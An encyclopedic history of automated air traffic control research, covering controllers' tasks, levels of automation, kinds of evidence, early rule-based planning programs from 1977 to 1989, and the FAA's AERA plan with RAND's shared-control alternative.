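# The history of research on automated air traffic control

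## What controllers do and how attempts to automate it are judged

Automated air traffic control is the use of computer programs to do an air traffic controller's work: predicting which aircraft will come too close to each other, choosing how to keep them apart, and giving the instructions. Researchers have pursued it for about half a century. The early programs followed rules written by people. Some recent ones use deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in simulated traffic. Neither kind of program yet makes the controller's decisions in daily service. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) still call air traffic control "a manual task". Several of them work for NATS, the company that controls en route traffic over the United Kingdom. Most of the research has been on en route control,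 the handling of aircraft between the climb away from one airport and the approach to the next.

### The controller's task

The controller's first duty is to prevent collisions and the second is to keep traffic moving, as Spencer explained in *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Air Traffic Control Automation* (1989), which describes an experimental program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. Each controller, or team of two, is responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector, with other sectors beside it and often above or below it. A controller may not let an aircraft leave the sector until the controller of the next one has accepted it. The two controllers also agree on where the transfer will happen and at what level the aircraft will arrive, which is called coordination. This limits the controller's freedom a good deal, since a manoeuvre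 that keeps two aircraft apart but delivers one of them at the wrong level passes the problem to the next sector.

European and American en route sectors typically have two controllers. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes how they share the work. The radar controller, also called the executive, has tactical control of the traffic already in the sector, speaking to the pilots and issuing instructions. The planner coordinates with adjacent sectors, mainly on traffic about to enter or leave. In light traffic one person may do both jobs.

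A clearance is an instruction or permission from control to a pilot. A flight usually needs only one clearance for its en route path, because the pilot has filed the route beforehand. It needs several for altitude, and controllers often let aircraft climb and descend in stages. The controller decides when an aircraft may change level and to which level, but the rate of climb depends on the pilot and the aircraft. A controller can also take over navigation by assigning a compass heading, which is called vectoring. The controller can do this only while radar shows where the aircraft is, and must then return the aircraft to a route it can fly unaided. Speed changes achieve little en route, and a single full turn in a holding pattern takes at least two minutes, so controllers solve most problems by changing headings and levels.

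All of this serves to maintain the separation minimum, the least distance the rules allow between aircraft. En route it is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so two aircraft may cross at the same point on the map if they are 1,000 feet apart in height. When Spencer wrote, aircraft above about 29,000 feet needed 2,000 feet of vertical separation, because altimeters were less accurate at height. *Application of Separation Minima in EUR/SAM Corridor* (2024), from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, gives 1,000 feet between 29,000 and 41,000 feet for approved aircraft in designated airspace. Australia's air traffic control provider, Airservices Australia, still requires 2,000 feet outside such airspace. A program of the 1980s therefore had fewer usable levels at cruising height than a program has now, so their results are not directly comparable.

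A conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum separation, and a loss of separation is an actual breach. A busy sector may produce many conflicts in an hour and no losses. Hunger and colleagues point out that not every conflict needs a controller to remove it, since a change in the wind may do so. Trainees learn a stricter habit than avoiding losses. It is called ensuring separation, and it means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows.

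### Five steps, and the computer's share of them

For the purposes of automation the job divides into five steps: predicting trajectories, detecting conflicts, choosing a resolution, issuing it and monitoring the result.

Trajectory prediction means computing where each aircraft will be, in three dimensions and time. Level flight along a known route is fairly easy to predict, but climbs are much harder. If a program predicts a climb of 2,000 feet a minute but the aircraft climbs at 1,500, then after ten minutes the aircraft is 5,000 feet below its predicted position, five times the vertical separation minimum. Programs still have to predict far ahead, because two airliners flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, close at 15 nautical miles a minute and cover the last 5 miles between them in 20 seconds.

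Conflict detection compares the predicted paths of each pair of aircraft. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs, which a computer can check easily. Checking them all would be hard for a person, but a controller can dismiss most of them at a glance.

The difficult part is resolving conflicts. Suppose a pilot wants to climb through the level of another aircraft that is crossing the flight path. The controller can stop the climb below the crossing aircraft, or turn the crossing aircraft behind the climbing one and let the climb continue. Either choice may create a new conflict with a third aircraft or prevent an aircraft from leaving the sector at its agreed level. According to Spencer, the central problem is that many factors affect a decision, many sequences of action could work, and the factors differ between sectors with the local geography and traffic flows.

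The controller then issues the clearance by voice or by datalink, which carries text messages between the ground and the aircraft. Finally, the controller monitors whether the pilot follows the clearance and the aircraft performs as expected.

In ordinary centres, computers do the first two steps. According to Carvell and colleagues, current tools predict flight paths and identify potential conflicts but don't suggest what to do about them. The *ARGOS Factsheet* from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that runs the control centre at Maastricht, describes controllers' existing aids the same way. A tool that detects conflicts without proposing a solution is called a conflict probe. The American example is the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), which was assisting controllers at six en route centres in 2003, according to Aviation Today's *PARR Resolving Problems Strategically*.

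Programs that take the third step have existed for decades, mostly in laboratories. One example is PARR, a set of resolution tools that Kirk, Bowen and colleagues described as an addition to URET. They worked at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Datalink has replaced some of the talking in the fourth step, although a person still decides what to send. It also automates part of the fifth step. In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx describes a scheme in which ground equipment checks each datalink clearance against data that the aircraft sends back.

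### Levels of automation

A level of automation is a step on a scale from tools that inform a controller to systems that decide and act alone. Four levels are most relevant here.

- Informing. A conflict probe such as URET shows that two aircraft will come too close, and the controller works out the remedy.
- Advising. A tool in DLR's experimental workstation draws a conflict-free trajectory in green beside the conflicting one, and the controller decides whether to use it.
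- Acting unless vetoed. In the arrangement that SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* calls "supervisor", the controller chooses which aircraft the automation will guide and can override it. (SESAR is the European Union's research programme for air traffic management.)
- Acting alone. EUROCONTROL intends its ARGOS system to carry out its own solutions under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

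A single workstation can operate at several of these levels of automation at once. The DLR workstation advises on trajectories, but it also automatically accepts requests from neighbouring sectors, such as a request for a new exit flight level, when they cause no conflict. A level of automation therefore describes a task better than it describes a system, and the phrase "fully automated" is vague unless the task and the traffic are specified.

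At level 1 of the SESAR scale, the human decides after seeing all the feasible options. At level 2, the automation calculates a solution, which the human evaluates and may improve. At level 3, the human acts as supervisor. At level 4, the system runs by itself under human supervision and proposes a return to a lower level when it nears the limits of the conditions it was designed for. The roadmap's targets for Europe are level 0, the bottom of the scale, in 2030, level 2 in 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, level 4 in 2045. The *European ATM Master Plan* (SESAR Joint Undertaking, 2025) also aims for full automation in certain phases by 2045.

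### Six kinds of evidence

Studies of automated control differ greatly in what they tested. In *Use of Distributed Real-Time Simulations in ATM Validation*, Kaltenhäuser, Morlang and colleagues distinguish between whether a system was built correctly and whether it was the right system to build. A program can pass every technical test and still be of no use to a controller. Six kinds of evidence recur in the history, each suited to a different question.

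A prototype demonstration shows whether a program can do the task at all, on problems its makers chose. Spencer noted that much depends on whether the traffic moves. In a static test, the program receives the positions, speeds and flight plans of a few aircraft and returns a solution, but the aircraft never fly it and no new aircraft arrive to disrupt it. Spencer compared such tests to chess problems, which involve some of the same skills as chess but are not full games. When the traffic moves, the program also has to handle the consequences of its earlier decisions.

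The plans, reports, budgets and recollections that make up a programme's record show what its sponsor intended and why the work went on or stopped, but they cannot establish whether the software would have kept aircraft apart. The long record of the FAA's plan for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA) includes *The AERA Concept* (Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis, 1981) and *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages* (Lipps and Swedish, 1983), which describes six software packages to be developed in sequence. Outside reviews provide a check on the sponsor's optimism. In *Airport and Air Traffic Control System* (1982), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged the FAA's wider modernisation proposals technologically feasible, but found that most of the programmes it reviewed lacked detailed figures for cost and benefit. Participants' memoirs, such as *AERA 3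 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024), supply motives that official papers leave out, though hindsight may distort them.

Fast-time simulation runs simulated traffic faster than real time, without human participants. Researchers can use it to test an algorithm on far more flights than a person could sit through. *The realistic consideration of human factors in model based simulation tools* presents it as the usual way to make a preliminary estimate of gains in capacity, safety and cost. However, a simulation's results about controllers and pilots only reflect what the modeller assumed about them.

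To study how controllers work with a tool, researchers use human-in-the-loop simulation, in which controllers handle simulated traffic in real time. Kaltenhäuser and colleagues regard it as the only setting with the controlled conditions and solid baseline needed to compare efficiency, capacity and human factors fairly. In the DLR study, for example, controllers worked simulated traffic in autumn 2023, first in pairs and then alone with six support tools, under two traffic loads. The researchers recorded separation infringements, missed exit levels and fuel burn. They counted infringements because mid-air collisions are far too rare to use as a measure. Hunger and colleagues found no loss of safety or efficiency with one controller at 80% of the sector's declared capacity. The trial covered only normal conditions, and every simulated aircraft had datalink.

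Human-in-the-loop simulations can also mislead. In *Controlling variance and sources of error*, a EUROCONTROL presentation, Kirwan wants the results to reflect natural differences between controllers, and lists what can distort them: controllers who do not know the tool or the airspace well enough, controllers "playing the game", unrepresentative traffic samples and experimenter bias. Carvell and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" differently, for tests in which a program controls the traffic while instructors watch and grade it. These tests measure how well the program controls traffic, but not how a controller would work with it.

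A trial on live data tests whether a system can handle real traffic and equipment. In shadow mode, the cautious form of such a trial, the system receives live data but sends no instructions. Field trials go further, and Kaltenhäuser and colleagues consider them crucial for studying, for example, how long a datalink message takes to arrive. They also explain why live trials come late and settle less than one might hope: full-scale trials are often very costly, they cannot test safety-critical questions, and they have no true baseline, because the same traffic cannot be run again without the new tool.

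An operating record shows what happened once controllers used a tool every day, and it is stronger evidence of whether the tool is usable than any simulation. Aviation Today cited studies estimating that URET saved airlines roughly $18 million a year at two centres, Indianapolis and Memphis, through more direct routes and fewer altitude restrictions. But traffic, staffing and procedures change in the same years as the software, so it is hard to tell how much the tool itself achieved. Such records also exist only for tools that someone already trusted enough to install.

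### The systems by date

The table gives the furthest stage each of eleven systems is known to have reached. ARGOS is still a prototype. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it was not yet in operation, and EUROCONTROL's *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026) records a contract, signed on 23 July 2026, for up to three years of further programming.

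| Date | System | Sponsor or home institution | Method | Furthest stage reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Wesson's program | University of Texas | Planning by simulation | Prototype; basic aspects of several training problems | Spencer |
| 1981 | Distributed planners | RAND Corporation | Cooperating expert systems | Research study | Spencer |
| 1981–1994 | AERA | FAA | Planning and decision aids, with full automation as a later phase | Laboratory evaluations with controllers; Congress cancelled the parent programme in 1994 | Kirk and colleagues; Nelson |
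| 1983 | Cross's program | University of Illinois | Qualitative reasoning about aircraft performance | Prototype; static conflicts | Spencer |
| 1984 | AIRPAC | MITRE | Rules | Prototype; static conflicts | Spencer |
| Late 1980s onward | PARR | MITRE | Resolution advice added to URET | Laboratory evaluations with controllers | Kirk and colleagues |
| 1989 | Spencer's program | Lincoln Laboratory | Rules and forward planning | Prototype; two training scenarios with moving traffic | Spencer |
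| In use by 2003 | URET | FAA and MITRE | Conflict probe | Operational service | Aviation Today |
| In development, 2026 | ARGOS | EUROCONTROL, Maastricht | Heuristics | Prototype | Carvell and colleagues; EUROCONTROL |
| January 2025 | Falcon | NATS, University of Exeter, Alan Turing Institute | Evolutionary optimisation | Simulator examination, not passed | Carvell and colleagues |
| January and August 2025 | Hawk | NATS, University of Exeter, Alan Turing Institute | Rules from expert interviews | Simulator examination, not passed | Carvell and colleagues |

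## Prototype demonstrations of programs that planned like controllers, 1977 to 1989

A few small research programs, most of them built by one or two people, provided the first evidence that a computer could plan like a controller. Several of the builders tested their programs on the simulated traffic problems that American en route centres used to train new controllers.

### Wesson's program and the training problems

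Robert Wesson, a doctoral student at the University of Texas, presented the earliest of these programs in *Planning in the World of the Air Traffic Controller* (1977). Spencer writes that Wesson was the first to apply artificial intelligence to air traffic control, and that he attempted the controller's whole job, while most later researchers took on one part of it.

A training problem lasts about an hour and uses simulated traffic in a real sector from the trainee's own region. Trainees work through a series of problems that starts with light traffic and ends with more than anyone expects on the busiest real day. A typical problem for a trainee with about three years' experience has thirty aircraft and fifteen conflicts, according to Cross (1983), in *Qualitative Reasoning in an Expert System Framework*, a thesis from the University of Illinois. These problems were a fairly good test of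 a program because training staff had written them for people, although researchers could still choose which ones to attempt.

Simulation was central to the method in Wesson's thesis, *Problem-Solving with Simulation in the World of an Air Traffic Controller*. The program looked ahead by running a model of the traffic forward. It chose its actions with a production system, which is a store of if-then rules and a procedure that repeatedly finds a rule whose "if" part matches the current facts and carries out its "then" part. For example, if two aircraft are level at the same height on crossing tracks, a rule might turn one of them behind the other. Programmers can add or change such a rule without rewriting the rest.

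The program dealt with conflicts one pair of aircraft at a time. It handled the basic aspects of several training problems this way, which showed that a program could keep controlling traffic as it developed. Cross saw a weakness in working by pairs. The program treats nine conflicts as nine separate problems, then has to search through the combinations of their solutions. Cross noted that novice controllers also work this way, while experienced ones see groups of conflicts that a single instruction can resolve.

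Wesson then joined a team at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, which also analysed the American AERA plan. The team asked whether a single central planner was needed. In *Distributed Intelligence for Air Fleet Control*, Steeb, Cammarata and colleagues (1981) compared six ways of dividing control among several processors. They worked out one in detail, with a separate processor for each aircraft. Inside each processor, cooperating "experts" would infer what other aircraft intended, generate and evaluate plans, monitor how the plans went and communicate with the other processors. The team hoped to improve speed, cost, reliability and flexibility. They presented an initial design and an illustrative scenario, so the work is evidence about how one might organise such a system more than about how well it would control traffic. Spencer found much of it inapplicable because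 the existing system, with its sectors and centres, could only change gradually.

### Programs that only resolved conflicts

Two programs of the early 1980s did less of the controller's job. They started from a list of predicted conflicts and searched for manoeuvres to resolve them.

Cross tried to make a program recognise groups in traffic as experienced controllers do. His program represented the traffic as a network, with aircraft as points and conflicts as links, and looked for patterns such as one aircraft meeting several others head-on. In a training problem from the Chicago centre, six aircraft had nine conflicts among them. The program reduced these to five subproblems, whereas experienced controllers Cross interviewed saw three.

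For each subproblem, the program picked an aircraft to move using rules of priority. For example, level aircraft had priority over climbing ones, and climbing aircraft over descending ones. The program then tried commands in order of preference and checked each against the aircraft's performance and the nearby traffic. For one airliner facing two others head-on, it tried a turn, then a climb, and finally accepted a descent to 37,000 feet. The turn failed partly because Cross had not yet written the code for it.

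Cross's program also used an unusual separation standard of 10 miles for most conflicts and 20 for overtaking. Controllers had kept aircraft 5 miles apart before their strike in the summer of 1981, 20 miles immediately after it, and 10 miles by the time Cross wrote. The program's results therefore don't carry over directly to traffic at the present minimum.

Cross's main interest was in whether the program could justify its plans. Controllers learn that jets burn less fuel at higher altitudes, so a program with that rule will favour a climb. To explain the rule, or to find where it fails, one needs the physics. In level flight thrust equals drag, and drag has two parts. In simplified form:

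D = AρV² + BW²/(ρV²)

Here ρ is the density of the air, V the aircraft's speed and W its weight, while A and B depend on its shape. The first term is parasitic drag, the resistance of the air to the airframe. The second is induced drag, a by-product of lift. Thinner air reduces the first and increases the second, so a climb may save fuel or waste it. At a fixed speed, drag is lowest when ρ = (W/V²)√(B/A), so a heavier aircraft has its lowest drag at a lower altitude, where the air is denser.

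The program stored these relations as a network of influences and traced whether a change would increase or reduce drag. When the two terms had opposite effects, it calculated the result. Cross gave the example of a heavily loaded Boeing 747 above its best altitude, which has to descend to save fuel. He wrote that this often surprises novice controllers. The example shows how a program can check a rule of thumb against the underlying equations, but it is not evidence that the program kept traffic apart any better.

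MITRE's AIRPAC, short for Advisor for Intelligent Resolution of Predicted Aircraft Conflicts, relied on controllers' rules alone. Curtis Shively, who developed it with Karl Schwamb, described it in the Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986), the report of an October 1985 workshop. The program had 98 rules in 26 sets and planned in stages, classifying the conflict, choosing a tactic, checking that the aircraft could carry it out, and calculating the turns or levels. The rules were in order of preference, and the search stopped at the first solution that passed. Shively called stopping there somewhat arbitrary, and left open whether a controller should see one solution or several.

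Some of AIRPAC's rules checked for ways to avoid a conflict and shorten the flight at the same time. For instance, if an aircraft's route had a bend just beyond the conflict, AIRPAC first considered sending the aircraft straight to the point after the bend.

In Shively's worked example, two aircraft were flying at 240 knots on crossing routes at 24,000 feet. AIRPAC had about ten minutes' warning and chose to delay the aircraft that would reach the crossing second, 19 seconds after the other. Its first option was to turn that aircraft behind the other, but a rule rejected this because the angle between the routes was too small. It then planned a detour that went right for three minutes, parallel to the original route for one, and left for three. The delayed aircraft would then cross two and a half minutes after the other, equivalent to 10 nautical miles at that speed.

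The user could ask why AIRPAC had rejected the first idea, read the rule responsible and change the angle in it. Controllers who knew nothing about the programming method suggested changes to the rules and watched the results. This is the best evidence in the Transportation Research Board report for writing a controller's knowledge as rules, because a controller could find a fault and see it corrected. The example took about 30 seconds on a general-purpose VAX computer and a few seconds on a machine built for the LISP programming language.

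AIRPAC was designed to rely on separate programs to predict conflicts and check whether its solutions created new ones. It also did not account for wind, severe weather, traffic flows, sector boundaries or local procedures.

### Why a fixed goal suited the work badly

Both programs solved only what Spencer called static problems, in which the aircraft never fly the solution. In continuing traffic, an aircraft held down to avoid one conflict is still low when another aircraft enters the sector ten minutes later, and may still need to climb before leaving. A solution that works for the original two aircraft can therefore make traffic harder to control over the next half-hour.

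The difference also affected the choice of planning method. Much of the artificial intelligence research on planning at the time started with a fixed goal and worked backwards, finding the subgoals that would lead to it and making sure the steps did not interfere with one another. The standard exercise was stacking toy blocks. A block was on the table at one step and on top of another block at the next, and the program did not describe the movement in between.

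Spencer gave two reasons why this would not work for air traffic. First, a great many future arrangements of aircraft are acceptable to a controller, so the program has no definite goal to work back from. Second, aircraft move continuously, so a statement such as "A is above B" may be true now and false in a minute. Whether it stays true long enough depends on rates of climb that nobody knows exactly.

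Chess programs were a better model. In most positions, a chess player can't work backwards from checkmate because there are too many possible checkmates and even more ways to reach them. Chess programs therefore search forwards, trying a move, following the likely replies and scoring the resulting position. Spencer's program did the same with clearances, using a flight simulation in place of the rules of chess.

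### Spencer's program

The Lincoln Laboratory program kept a current plan for the whole sector, with a route for every aircraft and the clearances to issue along it. The program used this plan to project each aircraft's future position and height. Because climb and descent rates are uncertain, it projected a range of possible heights for a descending aircraft, bounded by the slowest and fastest likely descents.

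A set of separate modules, which Spencer called plan critics, then examined the projection. Each looked for one kind of fault and returned a score, with higher scores for worse faults. The program multiplied each score by a weight and added the results:

S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here c₁ is the first critic's score, w₁ is that critic's weight, and S is the plan's total score. The weights determine trade-offs, such as how much worse a conflict is than a late descent. Spencer set them by trial and error, and suggested estimating the cost of each fault in dollars instead. The idea of ranking alternatives by a cost function came partly from an earlier Lincoln Laboratory project, Electronic Flight Rules, which offered automated conflict resolution to pilots flying visually.

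When a plan scored badly, the critics also suggested changes. The program made a new plan from each suggestion, projected it and scored it. Each critic had no information about the others, so a suggestion that fixed one fault might well cause another, which the program could detect only from the total score. The chosen plan stayed in force until an event such as the arrival of a new aircraft worsened its score.

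This design allowed programmers to add knowledge piece by piece, but the working version contained little knowledge. It had critics for three faults: a conflict, an arriving aircraft that could not descend in time, and an overflight (an aircraft only crossing the area) held too far from its requested altitude. It resolved most conflicts by changing altitudes. Where routes merged or one aircraft overtook another, it had one of them make a full turn to the right, without checking that the airspace for the turn was clear.

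The program also searched only one step deep. If a change removed a conflict but caused a second one, the program gave the new plan a bad score and dropped it, even if one more small change would have fixed the second conflict. This is still a concern with rules-based controllers. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) warns that without checks further ahead, resolving a local conflict may create a more severe one downstream.

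### A conflict over Albany

Spencer's worked example comes from the easiest training problem at the Boston centre, set in a high-altitude sector called Athens. An airliner, TW41, is at 37,000 feet and due to descend into Boston. M707, an overflight at 35,000 feet, will cross TW41's path over Albany. AC49, flying from New York to Montreal, will cross TW41's path a little further on. TW41 and M707 did not conflict in the original problem, so Spencer changed M707's timing to create a conflict.

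The plan has a score of zero until TW41 appears. The program then projects TW41's descent, finds the conflict with M707 and gives the plan a high score. The critic suggests four changes.

| Suggested change | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep TW41 below M707 | Removes the conflict but causes another with AC49; high score |
| Keep TW41 above M707 | No conflict, and still enough time to descend |
| Keep M707 above TW41 | Same score as keeping TW41 above |
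| Keep M707 below TW41 | Same score as keeping TW41 above |

Starting TW41's descent earlier would have taken it below both M707 and AC49, but finding that plan required a second step of search. Three acceptable plans remained, and the program picked one at random, holding TW41 high until it had passed M707. A controller would have had a reason to choose this plan, since it is generally better to leave an overflight alone, but the program had no critic for that preference.

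Under the accepted plan, TW41 would enter the airspace that AC49 needed if it descended at its fastest likely rate. The critic ignored this possibility because it gave more weight to the expected rate, but Spencer wrote that a more advanced planner might treat it as another conflict to resolve.

Then AC97 appears, on the same route as AC49 but bound for 33,000 feet, and the plan conflicts again. If TW41 stayed above AC97, it would have too little time to descend to 8,000 feet for the approach to Boston. It can't pass below AC97 either, because no permitted descent rate would take it over M707 and then under AC97. The program can instead keep AC97 either below or above TW41. The two options score the same, and it chooses to stop AC97's climb at 29,000 feet and clear it higher once the aircraft have passed.

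A static test would have missed the second conflict. The program's earlier decision to keep TW41 high had removed one way to resolve it. The program found another, which is good evidence for planning forwards from the current situation. The tied scores show that it still lacked much of a controller's judgement.

### Two scenarios out of eighteen

The program handled Boston's two easiest training scenarios without help. It kept aircraft apart, cleared them to their proper levels and coordinated their transfer to neighbouring sectors. It kept up with real time only in the easier of the two, on a computer that was also running the simulation and the displays. A faster machine would have helped, but Spencer also blamed the rule-based software. As similar facts accumulated, the number of possible matches between rules and facts grew explosively, and a small change to one rule could greatly alter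 the program's speed. Programmers also had to add ways to discard outdated conclusions as the aircraft moved and to keep rival plans separate, because the software had neither built in.

Spencer had aimed for a novice's proficiency in these two problems, and the demonstration met that standard. It supports a fairly narrow claim, because the Boston centre had eighteen problems and the easiest was undemanding. Spencer explained in the talk *Development Environment for an ATC Expert System*, given at the 1985 workshop, that the easiest problem contained no ready-made conflict between aircraft at the same altitude. The difficulty was letting aircraft climb and descend past one another without creating a conflict.

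The notes for Boston's instructors listed complications to add by hand. Two pilots would ask for headings to a navigation point, another would ask to leave controlled flight, and radar would fail in two neighbouring sectors, forcing the trainee to identify the arriving aircraft again. Spencer planned to leave out radar failures, weather and other less common events. That was a reasonable way to begin, but a busy sector most needs a controller when such events happen.

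Even a perfect result would have shown little about rare errors. A program that made one dangerous mistake per hundred hours of traffic, on average, would still have about a 98% chance of getting through two one-hour scenarios without making one. To measure safety, researchers needed many more hours of traffic, including situations in which things went wrong.

It was also unclear how many rules a controller program might need. When asked at the workshop, Spencer replied that 20 to 30 had handled surprisingly complex cases, and Shively said AIRPAC had 100. Four years later Spencer wrote that hundreds of considerations could affect whether a solution was acceptable, and that capturing and testing them would take extensive work. A few dozen rules may cover most of an ordinary hour, but the number needed for the remaining cases can't be inferred from that.

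None of this work measured a controller's workload either. The Lincoln Laboratory team chose to build a program that ran alone, and did not study how it would communicate with controllers and pilots or what would happen if a controller disagreed with it. Spencer said in 1985 that nobody yet knew how to certify such a system for operational use, particularly one whose rules each centre would keep adapting to its own traffic.

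Training exercises have remained a standard test, and Carvell and colleagues used them again in 2025. Spencer also proposed using the program as a training aid. Trainees could learn from it without its mistakes endangering anyone, while its developers tried it on the many problems the centres had already written.

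## The record of AERA, the American plan for full automation, 1981 to 1994

While a few researchers wrote programs for small groups of aircraft, the FAA was planning to automate the routine work of every en route centre in the United States. Work on the plan, called AERA, began before the controllers' strike of August 1981. OTA cites a MITRE paper from May 1979 on how AERA would operate, and Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis's concept report for the FAA is dated 24 March 1981. Domogala's *Back To The Future*, an article for the international federation of controllers' associations, places the start of the plan later, after the strike and the dismissal of more than 11,000 controllers. The strike may have made automation more attractive.

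### The case made in 1981

Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis began with the fuel that fixed procedures wasted. Flights from La Guardia airport in New York to Washington ideally cruised at 24,000 to 26,000 feet. Until shortly before the report, the rules limited them to 16,000 or 17,000 feet, where they burned 7 to 8% more fuel. Such limits kept separate streams of traffic apart, but Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis estimated that without one restriction in the Northeast, the chance of a conflict would be only 1%. The airspace had room, but controllers needed the rule because they had no time to coordinate each flight with neighbouring sectors. A computer that checked every flight could let most of them climb and resolve the rare conflict when it arose.

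The full system would project flights 10 to 30 minutes ahead, revise conflicting plans, and send clearances by datalink or computer-generated voice. Controllers would manage the system and take over situations too complex for its algorithms. Pilots could still negotiate with controllers.

Under AERA, a computer failure would leave controllers with more aircraft than they could handle unaided. The system would therefore continually compute backup clearances and store them at neighbouring centres and radio sites, which could send them to the aircraft after a failure. Traffic would thin out until controllers could separate it with whatever equipment still worked.

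Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis concluded that AERA was feasible with existing kinds of computer, that engineers could design it so that no system failure endangered an aircraft, and that its benefits would substantially exceed its costs. These were expert judgements about a system nobody had built. The FAA brought the team back to help plan the programme, so they were not outside reviewers.

OTA's assessment of January 1982 shows where the largest saving came from. The en route centres cost $375 million to run in 1979. The estimate multiplied this by 1.6 for growth in traffic and assumed that AERA would save half of the result:

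$375 million × 1.6 × 0.5 = $300 million a year

The halving was based on a preliminary estimate, which an FAA official gave OTA, that each controller could handle twice as many aircraft. The growth factor was also uncertain, because the FAA's ten-year forecasts had sometimes been 50% too high. If traffic grew by 30% instead of 60%, the same calculation would give about $244 million. Airlines might save another $250 million a year in fuel. But without detailed cost figures, outsiders could not check whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

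The safety argument was similarly incomplete. According to OTA, controllers' mistakes, such as forgetting something or coordinating badly, caused about 60% of losses of separation. Automation might prevent many of these, but the figure does not allow for new errors the software might introduce.

### One conflict through six packages

In 1983 Lipps and Swedish divided AERA into packages that would automate the work in stages. They called their descriptions a recommended line of development, and allowed that full automation might never come. Introducing everything at once would have required a great deal of retraining, and if the new system failed in the field, going back would have been very difficult. With smaller steps, the FAA could prove each package in service before adding the next. (EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre later rejected gradual automation.)

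Every package depended on trajectory prediction. In the first, AERA 1.01, a program would calculate each aircraft's path from its flight plan, its performance and the winds. It would then compare the paths, discarding distant pairs with a coarse filter and testing the rest more precisely. This check, called a conflict probe, could predict conflicts 20 minutes or more ahead. The centres already had an alarm called Conflict Alert, but it projected aircraft only two minutes ahead on their present headings.

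The program could correct a prediction when an aircraft ran early or late along its route, but it could not account for a clearance that nobody had entered. If a controller told a pilot to turn and did not type in the change, the program would keep checking a path the aircraft was no longer flying. Lipps and Swedish left open whether the probe should keep using such a path, which was wrong but might still be the best information available.

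Because predictions far into the future are uncertain, AERA 1.01 would distinguish advisory conflicts from priority conflicts. A priority conflict needed prompt action, but a controller could leave an advisory conflict alone for a while because it might disappear as the predictions improved. It was less clear which controller should receive the warning when two aircraft in different sectors were predicted to conflict in a third.

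AERA 1.02 would look further ahead for problems on unusual routes, warn of moving storms, and remind controllers of actions they had planned. Some centres already used programs for metering, which means delaying aircraft so that they reach a point at set times. AERA 1.02 would check the metering instructions for conflicts before a controller saw them.

The table follows one imaginary conflict through all six packages. Airliners A and B are both at 27,000 feet, on routes that cross 18 minutes from now.

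| Package | What the program does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Warns of the conflict, giving its place and time | Thinks of a solution, such as taking B down to 26,000 feet, tests it with the probe, instructs the pilot and types in the change |
| 1.02 | Also gives a reminder when B's descent is due | Can enter the descent in advance, then issues the clearance when the reminder appears |
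| 2.01 | Suggests that B descend | Chooses the level, tests the plan and issues the clearance |
| 2.02 | Offers several complete solutions, such as B down to 26,000 feet, A up to 28,000 or a turn for B | Picks one, reads the clearance and approves it for sending by datalink |
| 2.03 | Offers only its best solution; after approval, displays the clearance and sends it when a set time has passed | Approves the solution, then can hurry, hold or cancel the clearance |
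| AERA 3 | Chooses a solution and sends it, with advance notice to the controller where feasible | Need do nothing, but can change or cancel the plan |

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) later described automation along three dimensions: gathering information, choosing an action and carrying it out. The two AERA 1 packages mostly automate information gathering. AERA 2.01 begins to automate the choice of action, and from 2.02 onwards the program also carries out part of the action.

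The change from 2.02 to 2.03 reverses what happens when the controller does nothing. In 2.02 the clearance is not sent until the controller approves it. In 2.03 the controller still has to approve the solution, but the clearance then goes out unless the controller stops it. This saves time if the solution is still good. But if another controller has just agreed to send a third aircraft through at 26,000 feet, the first controller has to notice the problem before the time runs out. In AERA 3 the controller no longer gives even the first approval, and may learn of a manoeuvre only from a notice on the screen.

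The solutions would also become harder for the controller to judge. By 2.03, a single turn might resolve two conflicts and absorb part of a delay. That could be better than three separate instructions, but some of the reasons for it might involve traffic the controller was not watching. Lipps and Swedish still left ultimate responsibility with the controller, even in AERA 3.

### RAND's alternative of shared control

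A RAND study for the FAA, *Scenarios for Evolution of Air Traffic Control* (November 1981), had already argued against giving controllers this role. Robert Wesson, who had written the 1977 planning program, wrote the study with several colleagues. OTA's *Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* (1982) reprints the study's conclusions and gives the FAA's reply.

The RAND team's main concern was safety. The better AERA worked, the less its human managers would question it, and the more likely it was that a failure would go unnoticed. The managers might also have to take over when something unusual happened, but the team found no conclusive evidence that people could do this, and some human factors specialists thought they couldn't.

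The team also doubted the savings. AERA might double productivity in high-altitude sectors and the transition sectors below them, but these were the simplest sectors, and the worst bottlenecks were elsewhere. The number of controllers might almost double before AERA arrived, which would further reduce its effect on the workforce as a whole. Because the plan depended on making the right technical choices at the right times, a failure could leave the FAA with the old way of working, years late and at greater cost.

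RAND proposed what it called shared control, which had the same technical parts as AERA: datalink, planning aids, a program to carry out plans and another to monitor aircraft. But the FAA would introduce them as separate tools, and each controller would decide which tasks to give the computer. In the conflict between A and B, for example, a controller might tell a planning tool to keep A level and look for a solution that moved only B. Computers would still have primary responsibility for routine separation, while controllers directed them and dealt with the wider traffic situation.

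The FAA replied that shared control could not provide the gradual improvements the agency required. It also expected an automated system to be more reliable than one in which controllers took an active part. Beyond a certain point, it argued, it was unsound to back up an automated system with a less reliable human one.

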